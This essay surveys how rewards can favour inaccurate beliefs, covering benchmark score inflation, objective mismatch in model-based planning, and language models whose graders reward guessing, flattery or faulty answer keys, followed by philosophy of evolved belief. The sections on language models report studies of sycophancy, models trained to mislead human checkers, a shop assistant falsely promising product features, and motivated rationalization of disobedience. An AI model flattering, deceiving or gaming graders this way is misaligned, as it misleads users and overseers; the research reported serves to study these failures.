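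Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess in the leader's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To test the correction, models were ranked on half of a benchmark's tasks and retested on the other half. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average before correction and 0.73 after. A larger benchmark also reduces the excess, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

The correction covers only luck in which tasks a benchmark includes. It doesn't cover faulty answer keys, which a later section discusses, or developers who submit only their best result. If a developer tests ten versions of a model on 500 tasks, and each version has a true success rate of 80%, the best score will be nearly three percentage points too high on average, assuming independent results. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, so the real excess is probably smaller.

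A buyer can reasonably choose the cheapest model in the top tier of a large benchmark, because models that are hard to tell apart there are usually about equally good at its tasks. Models that share the top tier of a small benchmark may still differ a great deal. The largest excess, 3.86 points, was on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of the 81 models shared the top tier. A buyer using that test would do better to try several of the 19 on a few hundred tasks of her own.

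## Planning systems whose less accurate model earns more reward

Unlike a forecaster in a contest, a planning system is rewarded only for the actions it bases on its predictions, not for the predictions themselves. Reinforcement learning trains a system by making it more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a numerical reward. In the model-based version, the system also learns a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. The system acts, records what happens, adjusts the model to fit the records, uses the model to plan its next actions, and repeats the cycle. To plan, it typically simulates many sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out only the first action, and plans again from the new situation.

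Engineers usually train the model to predict as accurately as possible and expect better plans to follow, but often they don't.

### Thirty minutes or thirty-one

Suppose a delivery van can take either of two routes, and a planner sends it down the one with the shorter predicted time.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Average error | Choice | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 30 | 31 | | | |
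| Nearly right model | 31 | 30 | 1 | Route 2 | 1 |
| Badly wrong model | 20 | 40 | 9.5 | Route 1 | 0 |

The badly wrong model does better because the choice depends only on which route is quicker. A perfect model would do just as well, since it would also choose route 1.

Accuracy still limits the damage. Suppose that no prediction is wrong by more than *e* minutes. The chosen route then takes at most *e* minutes longer than predicted. Its predicted time is no longer than that of the best route, which is at most *e* above the best route's true time. Therefore

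time on the chosen route ≤ time on the best route + 2e.

The loss from acting on a model is at most twice the model's largest error. The van can therefore lose at most 2 minutes by following the nearly right model, but up to 20 by following the badly wrong one.

The bound depends on the largest error, which can be big even when the average error is tiny. Suppose there are 100 routes, of which 99 take 30 minutes and one takes 45. A model that is exactly right about the 99 but predicts 25 minutes for the slow one has an average error of 0.2 minutes. The planner will choose the slow route every time and lose 15 minutes, because choosing the best prediction favours options that the model overrates. A model that adds 10 minutes to every route has an average error of 10 minutes, but the planner loses nothing by using it. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes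 how an agent may seek out the few situations in which an accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one.

Long plans make the problem worse because small errors accumulate. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) quotes a standard bound on the gap between the total reward a model predicts and the total the agent actually gets. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to that of the step before. Suppose γ is 0.99 and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so the total cannot exceed 100. An average model error of only 0.0001, on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, then gives a bound of about 140. Because the gap can never be more than 100, this bound guarantees nothing, even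 if the agent keeps behaving exactly as it did when it collected the data.

### Carts and cheetahs

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem and were the first to study it systematically, in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Objective mismatch arises when engineers train a model to predict accurately but then use it to earn reward.

They collected 1,000 models for cartpole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal has to run. They measured accuracy by likelihood, the probability a model gave to what happened one step later. On records of expert performance, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. The trend weakened as the records covered more of the possible situations, and data from the whole range showed no clear relationship. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For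 Economics* (2026) gives 0.07 as the lowest correlation for half-cheetah.

That figure is not very surprising, because much of the whole range consists of situations that a competent controller never gets into, and accuracy there earns no reward. But ordinary training does not distinguish those situations from the ones that affect reward. When Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models on data from the whole range and tested them at each stage of training, reward and accuracy peaked at very different times.

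They also tried to make a model less useful for planning without making it less accurate. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward. The search heavily penalized any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. The two models' plans looked alike except at one moment, when a small difference in prediction changed the outcome. Because the researchers searched for this failure, the experiment doesn't show how often it happens by accident. It does show that models with similar scores on a fixed set of records can differ greatly in how well they work for planning.

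### Training a model for its use

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that propose remedies. Most of the remedies change what the model learns, which helps most when the model is too limited to be accurate about everything. They also tie the model to the task its engineers trained it for.

The simplest remedy is to give some errors more weight than others. Lambert and colleagues gave full weight to data on an expert's path through the cartpole task and less to data further away. The system then learned the task from fewer examples. But the method requires knowing the best path in advance, which is what the planner is supposed to find. Reward also fell when the training data stayed too close to that path, because the controller sometimes strayed from it and the model had learned too little about nearby states. Other methods get their weights from the learning process. *Gradient-aware* methods,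 as *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes them, make the model most accurate where small changes to the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, have a large effect on reward. If the goal changes, the situations where accuracy matters change too, possibly to ones that were given little weight in training.

Grimm, Barreto and two colleagues went further in 2020 with the value equivalence principle. The value of a state is the total future reward expected from there. To compare actions, a planner needs only the immediate reward of each and the expected value of the state that follows, not a prediction of which state that will be. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and ways of assigning values to states, if this calculation always gives the same results with either model.

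Suppose a warehouse robot can send a parcel down a chute, which delivers it to bay A or bay B with equal probability. A parcel is worth 10 at A, 0 at B and 5 at bay C, though the chute never delivers to C. The robot can instead carry the parcel itself, which is worth 5.5. The next week, the orders change, and a parcel is worth 0 at A, 10 at B and 20 at C.

| Prediction for the chute | Expected value, week 1 | Choice | Expected value, week 2 | Choice |
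|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 50% A, 50% B | 5 | Carry | 5 | Carry |
| Nearly accurate: 60% A, 40% B | 6 | Chute | 4 | Carry |
| Value equivalent in week 1: always C | 5 | Carry | 20 | Chute |

In the first week, the model that is always wrong about where parcels go makes the right choice, and the nearly accurate one doesn't. In the second week, the reverse is true. The chute hasn't changed, so a system that had learned where parcels really go could plan again with the new values, but the value-equivalent system has to learn about the chute again.

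More tasks leave less room for this kind of error. A model that gives the right expected value for every possible assignment of values must have the right probabilities, because one such assignment gives A a value of 1 and every other bay 0. The frog that saw only what mattered to its eggs ran into the same problem when it had to find larvae. (A later section covers proofs that sufficiently capable agents need accurate world models.)

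Decision-focused learning trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions that result. In the van's case, the program predicts both times, chooses a route, and receives a penalty equal to the minutes lost. The nearly right model gets a penalty of 1 and the badly wrong model gets none, so training would change only the nearly right one. This is difficult in practice because a slight adjustment to a prediction rarely changes the choice. If the prediction of 31 minutes becomes 30.9, the van still takes the slower route and the penalty stays the same, which gives no information about whether the adjustment was in the right direction. A common solution is to replace the all-or-nothing choice with a smooth approximation during training.

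The counterpart in reinforcement learning is differentiable planning, which uses the final reward to adjust every part of the planning calculation, including the model. Lambert and colleagues thought such approaches would solve the mismatch exactly in theory but had proved hard to scale to complex systems.

A model trained only on decisions can also fail when a new option appears. Suppose a train starts carrying the parcels in a reliable 25 minutes. The badly wrong model still predicts 20 minutes for route 1, so the planner keeps using the van, which takes 30. With the nearly right model, the planner would choose the train. The badly wrong model is also useless for telling customers when a parcel will arrive.

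Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy together on a single objective, and the best model for this objective is optimistic by design. It gives each possible sequence of events a probability proportional to its true probability multiplied by its reward. If two equally likely outcomes bring rewards of 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%, so it predicts an average reward of 2.5 when the true average is 2. Training corrects for this by reducing the reward for transitions that are less likely in reality than in the model, so the objective never overstates how well the policy will do. The false model is useful here only with this correction, which requires a separate estimate of how far the model departs from reality. The researchers found that optimism could help a system explore, and their practical method matched earlier ones and did better on some hard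 exploration tasks.

Training a model to predict accurately doesn't fully protect a system from change either, because the training data come from what the system was already doing. In Balloch (2024), *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, agents had to cross a grid in which stepping on lava ended the episode with a penalty. The lava then became safe, which opened a shortcut. DreamerV2, which plans with a learned model of its surroundings, never found the shortcut, because an agent that has learned to avoid lava collects no evidence that lava has become safe. When DreamerV2 could not avoid encountering the change, such as when a different key opened a door, it adapted faster than the two systems Balloch compared it with. The environment changed in these tests but the goal did not, so they are only indirect evidence about what task-specific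 models give up.

### World models in 2025 and 2026

Some recent world models are large video generators that predict what a robot would see after each possible action. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a shift in how researchers judge these models, from whether their predictions look plausible to whether they lead to good decisions.

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested several such models as aids to an agent that had to move around and identify partly hidden objects. Without a world model, the agent succeeded 50.3% of the time. Wan2.1, a generator with 14 billion parameters, raised this to 58.3%. SVD, with only 1.5 billion, reached 61.0% after further training on records of actions and the views that followed. The best result, 64.8%, came from a commercial generator without the extra training. Success rose with how closely the predicted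 views matched the true ones, but attractive pictures did not guarantee it. So the mismatch here was mostly between how good the pictures looked and how useful they were, and accuracy about the effects of actions seems to have helped.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 measures of video quality into one score for each of 14 models. The score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings but only 0.360 with success at planning a robot's actions. This doesn't prove a large gap between video quality and planning success, because the paper tested only six models as planners, on two tasks. If the 0.360 correlation is based on those six, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.91. The score also includes aesthetic quality, which has little to do with accuracy.

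A planning system can earn less reward as its model becomes more accurate. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) provides the clearest recent example, using small models of a simulated lunar lander trained on flights by human pilots. In five of eight runs with the same code, the reward from planning collapsed during training, although the models' error on recorded flights held out of training kept falling. In a comparison of five runs, the one with the largest error late in training earned by far the most reward. With one starting configuration, the reward collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another.

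Smolyanskiy and Shock checked 108 statistics calculated from the models and the recorded flights. None reliably predicted a collapse, and they withdrew their earlier claim to have found one that did. The penalty for a crash was 100 points, but when a model simulated a crash in advance, it predicted a loss of only 7 to 10. This was true of every run, so it can't explain why only some collapsed. None of the runs collapsed on a second task, moving a simulated arm, so the problem may depend heavily on the task.

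A more accurate model can also earn more reward. *ε-WM* (2026) compares eleven models that all used the same planner on a control task with failing joints. The model that predicted most accurately over several steps also earned the most reward. This is only one task, and we can infer little from the top model about how accuracy related to reward among the other ten.

Sometimes better predictions don't improve a planner's results because the planner can't use them. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, built robot planners on large pretrained vision models such as V-JEPA 2. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not let the planner guide the robot towards more distant targets. They then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. With the planner looking five steps ahead, success still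 fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty, compared with 40% for the learned model at twenty steps.

The fault lay in the planner's scoring, which favored whatever brought the robot closest to the target within five steps, even though a robot may have to move its gripper away from an object before it can grasp it. Planning badly from an accurate model breaks the first assumption behind Good's theorem, that the agent acts optimally on its beliefs. When the researchers gave the planner intermediate targets five steps ahead, taken from an expert's solution, its success rate on whole tasks rose from 30% to 76%. In an earlier comparison, the same planner with similar intermediate targets but an untrained model succeeded 0.8% of the time.

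## Language models rewarded for answers that are not true

Developers build a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it to give useful answers, often by reinforcement learning. Unlike a planning system's predictions, a language model's answers earn reward directly, so somebody has to grade them. A false or overconfident answer can earn more than an honest one if the grader gives no credit for "I don't know", prefers pleasing answers to correct ones, or uses a faulty answer key.

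### A guess beats silence

A language model hallucinates when it confidently produces a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. They prove that under such grading "I don't know" is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains invented details.

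OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The last three rows of the table below give the average score per question under different penalties for a wrong answer.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
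| Score with no penalty | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −2.01 | −0.56 |

With no penalty, o4-mini ranks higher, although it makes nearly three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*, and that graders deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right then expects

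p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The paper's September 2025 version prints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) This is the formula for the animal deciding whether to run, with a wrong answer as the false alarm and a withheld correct answer as the miss.

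With a penalty of 3, both models in the table score lower than a program that always replies "I don't know". But neither model was told about a penalty, and they might have answered fewer questions if they had been. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state the threshold. They want this done in the main benchmarks too, because a few special tests that reward caution have little effect when hundreds of others reward guessing.

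Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises a model's expected score on these benchmarks, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from grading. Some of it starts in pretraining. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones, and prove that, under certain conditions, a pretrained model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements from an even mixture of true and false ones. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance in these cases, but developers who want a high benchmark score have a reason not to.

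Guessing doesn't require a false belief. A model that gives a date a 10% chance and a model that is certain of it will write the same date and earn the same reward. Accurate credences still help a model choose its best guess, much as good probabilities helped the forecasters who exaggerated to win contests. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. That looks more like guessing than a firm but mistaken belief.

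### Answers that people like

Many questions have no answer key, so developers often train models on human approval instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and those predictions become the first model's reward.

In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants often changed their answers to agree with users. In the human judgments they analysed, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a mistake to a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check each answer. Training the models for approval did not make them more accurate, but it made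 people accept wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Part of the new reward had come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

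In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how a small language model, Llama-3-8b, responds when an honest answer would disappoint the user. The model acted as the AI assistant for an imaginary online shop, where buyers could see a product's price but had to ask the assistant about its features. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the feature a buyer wanted. The table shows how often the model claimed that the product had that feature, before and after training for user satisfaction.

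| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase. The assistant also *paltered* more, meaning it misled people with true statements, such as by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering was associated with worse purchases. The researchers measured how well each purchase suited the buyer, and by that measure the loss associated with paltering nearly doubled after training.

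The shop was an extreme case, because buyers could not check the claims and were always happiest with the cheapest product if it had the feature. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, training increased each of four misleading habits by about 8 to 10%, compared with 27 to 58% in the shop.

### When the answer key is wrong

Automatic grading removes the reward for flattery, but the grader can still be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. Faulty tests are probably less common in the remaining tasks, since the audit focused on those that models often failed.

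For example, suppose the task is to write a program that refuses negative payments, but the hidden test also requires an error message with a particular wording. A programmer who solves the stated problem will fail unless she happens to choose the same words. A model that remembers the original solution can reproduce them, so the score rewards memory over the ability to solve the problem. This is a realistic worry, because the audit found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training.

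Four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use language models as graders, which may occasionally accept a confident but wrong guess.

If an answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, a model that always gives the true answer averages 0.95 points per question, while a model that has learned the key's mistakes averages 1. The second model has to know what the key says, but its beliefs about the world can be as accurate as the first model's. Penalties for errors widen the gap. With a threshold of 0.9, each answer marked wrong loses 9 points, so the truthful model's average falls to 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, while the other model's stays at 1. Penalizing errors to discourage guessing therefore works well only when the key is reliable.

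### Belief and report

Training may change what a model represents as true, or only what it outputs. If only the outputs change, researchers might recover the accurate information by asking in another way or by examining the model's internal activity. Training for approval seems to change mostly the outputs, but other rewards may change how a model uses evidence. The evidence for this comes mainly from small models and depends on how researchers measure a model's beliefs.

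Liang and colleagues measured beliefs by asking their models multiple-choice questions and recording the probability of each answer. They calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between those probabilities and what the model claimed. It is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. They conclude that the model had mainly become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it.

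The index can also rise simply because a model makes claims more readily. Suppose its beliefs are equally likely to be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and it makes a claim whenever its belief is above 40%. The index is then 0.13. If the threshold drops to 20%, the index rises to 0.29, even though the model's claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. The shop experiment is more direct evidence of indifference to truth, because the trained model usually promised a feature even when it had information that the feature was missing. It made the promise more often when the feature was present, so its claims were still related to the facts.

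Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options closely matched how often they were correct, but afterwards the match was worse. Training could have changed what the model believes, or only the probabilities it reports. Surveys of partisans face a similar difficulty, since people's answers about unemployment change when someone pays them to be right.

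Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked at internal activity instead. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as an expert's suggested answer, and studied cases where the model's written reasoning never mentioned the hint. They trained probes, programs that predict something about a model from its internal activity. At the end of the reasoning, a probe identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time for two of the three models, even when the model had chosen a different answer. Other probes used activity from before the model wrote anything to predict whether the hint would change its answer. They were about as accurate as a separate language model that read all the reasoning afterwards.

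So a model can contain information that its written reasoning leaves out. But finding the hint with a probe doesn't show that the model represents the hinted answer as true. Mirtaheri and Belkin also didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tracked how models' reasoning changed during training. They rewarded one copy of Llama 3 8B for recommending safe options and another for recommending risky ones, then instructed each copy to do the opposite. As training went on, both disobeyed more often and increasingly reinterpreted the instructions to justify what they had learned to recommend. Howe and Carroll found the same pattern when they rewarded models for choosing immediate or delayed payoffs, or for complying with harmful requests. One model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because the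 anger it caused would lead to change.

Another language model scored how far the reasoning was motivated, meaning directed towards a conclusion the trained model already favoured. One of the researchers also scored 50 examples, and the two scores were within one point of each other on a five-point scale in 46 of them. The results resemble those of the debaters who came to believe in randomly assigned sides, since the training determined which side each copy argued for. But we can't tell whether a model believed its arguments. Howe and Carroll note that written reasoning can faithfully record how a model reached its answer and still be motivated. Each test had only about 60 questions, and the trend was less smooth when the researchers used simpler instructions.

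Some evidence suggests that reward affects how a model revises its beliefs. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a medical case, question a simulated patient and choose an answer. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 61%. The researchers then replaced everything the patient said with "Unknown". The untrained model's accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points, but the trained model's by only 5.5. The trained model also kept to its first judgment more consistently.

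Zou and colleagues describe how this kind of training can get stuck because a good question earns no extra reward if the model ignores the reply, and a model that asks poor questions gets little practice in using replies. Another possibility is that the trained model learned more from the written case, which left less for the patient to add. That would be a real improvement, and it could explain both results.

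### Beliefs that don't guide the answer

A model may also state a reasonable belief and then answer as if it hadn't. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three models that can read images played games such as finding an object hidden under one of four cups. Before each action, the model wrote down which answers were still possible. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model had listed several possibilities, it answered anyway 3 to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the set of games.

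Guessing is a poor strategy in the cups game. With two cups left, a guess is right half the time, while lifting one more cup reveals the answer for a small deduction for delay. A reward for the final answer therefore favours lifting the cup on average. But each lucky guess earns full reward in its round, and training then makes guessing more likely. If "I don't know" earns nothing, by contrast, guessing is the best strategy.

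When Sin and colleagues trained models on final answers alone, average accuracy fell by 1 percentage point with one standard method and by 5 with another. But they had found the mismatch between belief and action before training the models, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning caused it.

### Rewarding calibration

If ordinary rewards encourage overconfidence, developers could reward calibration directly. In 2025, Damani, Puri and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their models gave an answer and a confidence *q*, and earned 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier score of *q*. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

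p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

The model therefore maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating confidence *p*. For a guess with a 10% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.01 if the model states 10% confidence and −0.63 if it states 90%. The reward doesn't stop the model from guessing, but it favours stating accurately how likely the guess is to be right.

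Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules work too, provided that the penalty has a limit. A logarithmic penalty, which adds the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, has no limit. With this penalty, the honestly labelled 10% guess has an expected reward of −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. Even with the Brier penalty, the honest guess beats the deliberate error by only 0.01, which gives the model little incentive to find the best guess when all of them are poor.

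In their experiments, the new reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary training made calibration worse. But calibration was often still poor on unfamiliar tasks, and a model could be highly confident in contradictory answers. The method also needs a reliable answer key. If a faulty test rejects half of all correct solutions, a model that is sure its program is correct earns the most reward on average by stating 50% confidence, because the reward depends on whether the program passes the test.

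In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to track the situation in tasks with many steps and another to choose actions. In text adventure games, the first model wrote claims such as where an object was, labeled each from "confirmed" to "unknown", and earned reward partly for the accuracy of its labels. The better of two versions won 79% of games, compared with 74% for a model trained only on winning. The Brier score of the claims improved from 0.40 to 0.28 as evidence accumulated during a game. On the usual scale, however, a model that gave every claim a 50% chance would score 0.25, so the labels were still not very informative.

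Sin and colleagues also tried rewarding accurate beliefs, with less success. When they rewarded one model only for writing down the right possibilities, it did no better than the untrained model on the training games and worse on the other two sets. Perhaps belief rewards worked better in the adventure games because the model that chose actions was given only the stated beliefs and the latest observation, so it had to rely on those beliefs. Sin's models were also given the full history.

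Sin and colleagues succeeded when they rewarded the decision to answer or keep looking. During training, a simulator calculated the correct credence in each possible answer from the evidence so far. A model lost about 7 points for guessing between two equally likely cups, even if it guessed right, and almost nothing for lifting another cup. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average, and the models now answered on at most 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several possibilities.

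The lists did not become consistently more accurate, and with equally strong evidence the trained models' answers were no more accurate than before. The trained models did better because they waited for more evidence, although they ended 9 to 11% of games without an answer, compared with about 1% for two of the three untrained models. The gains carried over to simulated kitchen tasks for which the researchers had no exact credences. But the training needs a simulator that can list every possible answer and work out which ones the evidence allows, and such a simulator exists for few of the questions people ask a chatbot.

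## When reward does favour an accurate model of the world

Training rewarded Sin's models for what they did, and their stated beliefs did not reliably improve. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga thinks human belief has the same problem, because natural selection rewards behaviour and so cannot favour true beliefs over false ones that would produce the same behaviour.

### Paul and the tiger

Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who runs away from a hungry tiger. In a passage that the philosopher Stephen Law (2009) quotes, Paul wants to be eaten, but whenever he sees a tiger he runs off to look for a better prospect, because he thinks this one is unlikely to eat him. His false belief and odd desire together save his life, and many other such pairs would also make him run. Plantinga concludes that our ancestors' survival is poor evidence that their beliefs were true.

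Plantinga (2000), in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, holds that people who accept both evolution and naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, should doubt their own faculties. *Evolution versus Naturalism* adds that this doubt spreads to every belief those faculties produce, including the belief in evolution and naturalism, so accepting both is self-defeating. Cross, in *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism*, points out that the conclusion is about whether anyone can rationally believe naturalism, not whether it is true.

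One version of the argument gives each belief an even chance of being true. If the beliefs were independent, the chance that at least 75 out of 100 were true would be about one in 3.5 million. But the same eyes and memory produce Paul's beliefs about tigers, deer and rivers, so these beliefs will tend to be right or wrong together. Selection can also act only on variants that arise, and a mutation is unlikely to produce a brain that invents a new false belief and a matching desire for every danger. Fitelson and Sober, in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, argue that Plantinga's reasoning about probabilities contains serious errors.

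Plantinga also argues that if naturalism and evolution are true, the content of a belief probably has no effect on behaviour. Law (2012), in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, replies that this overlooks a plausible conceptual link between content and behaviour. For example, a brain state may count as the belief that there is water to the south partly because it tends to send thirsty people south. A state that reliably made people avoid tigers would then be hard to interpret as the belief that tigers are harmless.

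The simplest reply is that true beliefs often help people survive. Griffiths and Wilkins (2010), in *When do evolutionary explanations of belief debunk belief?*, consider how well this reply works for morality, religion and science. People who are wrong about where a tiger is are more likely to die, so selection should make everyday beliefs of this kind fairly accurate. On their view, as *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism* explains it, a mind may track fitness by tracking truth, so the two need not conflict. Griffiths and Wilkins defend common sense and science but not moral or religious belief. Being right about quarks did not help our ancestors survive, but people can check physics with senses and reasoning that selection did shape. Some philosophers have answered with a similar defence of Christian belief, based on cultural evolution.

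Several theorems about agents address how varied Paul's life has to be before his odd beliefs get him into trouble.

### A regulator that models nothing

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that a regulator must be a model of a system to regulate it well. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), they proved that the simplest of the best regulators must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. Roughly, the state of the system determines what the regulator does, though the regulator may respond to several states in the same way.

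*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that a regulator could take the same action in every state and still count as a model. By this standard, a lamp that is always on in a windowless room is a model of the weather, because it keeps the room equally bright in all weathers. Predictability is also a strange measure of success, since an oven that burned every loaf equally would get a perfect score.

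Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove the broader result that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, as the lamp's would be.

### Agents that cope with change

The lamp needs no information about the weather because nothing it does depends on the weather. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes.

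Suppose a leopard comes near Paul's camp on one morning in ten, and the birds fall silent on exactly those mornings. Guarding the camp needlessly loses him 1, and leaving it unguarded when the leopard is near loses him 4, so his decision threshold is a 20% chance of a leopard. Whether he thinks that leopards silence birds or that silence attracts leopards, he guards the camp on quiet mornings and does equally well.

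One day he learns that children have scared all the birds away. If leopards silence birds, the chance of a leopard is still 10% and he should go out, but if silence attracts leopards, he should stay in. To choose well on that morning too, he needs to be right about which causes which.

Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this. Their agent makes a single decision, which does not affect the environment, and the measure of success is known. The agent also knows what has changed, and it chooses well after every change in a large class, including random mixtures of changes. An investigator can vary the mixture, find the points where the agent's best choice switches, and use them to work out the causes and probabilities of everything that influences its success. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best ones, the errors in these probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall,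 and the investigator may miss some weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough for nearly optimal choices after such changes.

The proof covers almost all environments. One exception is an environment where some variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average, so that no choice depends on that variable. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

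### One task, then several

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals, which makes it a better match for Plantinga's example.

Suppose a tiger always catches a man who stays put and follows a running man 60% of the time. If Paul only has to survive, he should run however likely he thinks the tiger is to follow him. His running is consistent with an estimate of 0% or 100%, and also with a belief that the tiger wants a race.

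He now has more tasks. In each, he will run from a tiger once a day for four days and must first choose between two plans. Digging pits along his path works if the tiger follows on more than *r* days, and storing food there works if it follows on *r* days or fewer. The number *r* differs from task to task.

| r | Chance that pits work | Chance that storing food works | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
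| 0 | 97% | 3% | Pits |
| 1 | 82% | 18% | Pits |
| 2 | 48% | 52% | Food |
| 3 | 13% | 87% | Food |

If Paul always chooses the better plan, he switches from pits to food at *r* = 2. An accurate calculator would switch there only if it put the tiger's chance of following between about 39% and 61%. With 20 days instead of four, the same kind of choice narrows the range to 57–62%.

If Paul thinks the figure is 20%, he chooses food at *r* = 1 and succeeds 18% of the time instead of 82%. An odd desire, such as wanting his plans to fail, would correct that mistake by making him choose pits, but he would then get the other three tasks wrong. He would need different odd desires for different tasks, and each would have to fit the true figure of 60%.

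Richens and colleagues base their proof on choices like these, under the following conditions.

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
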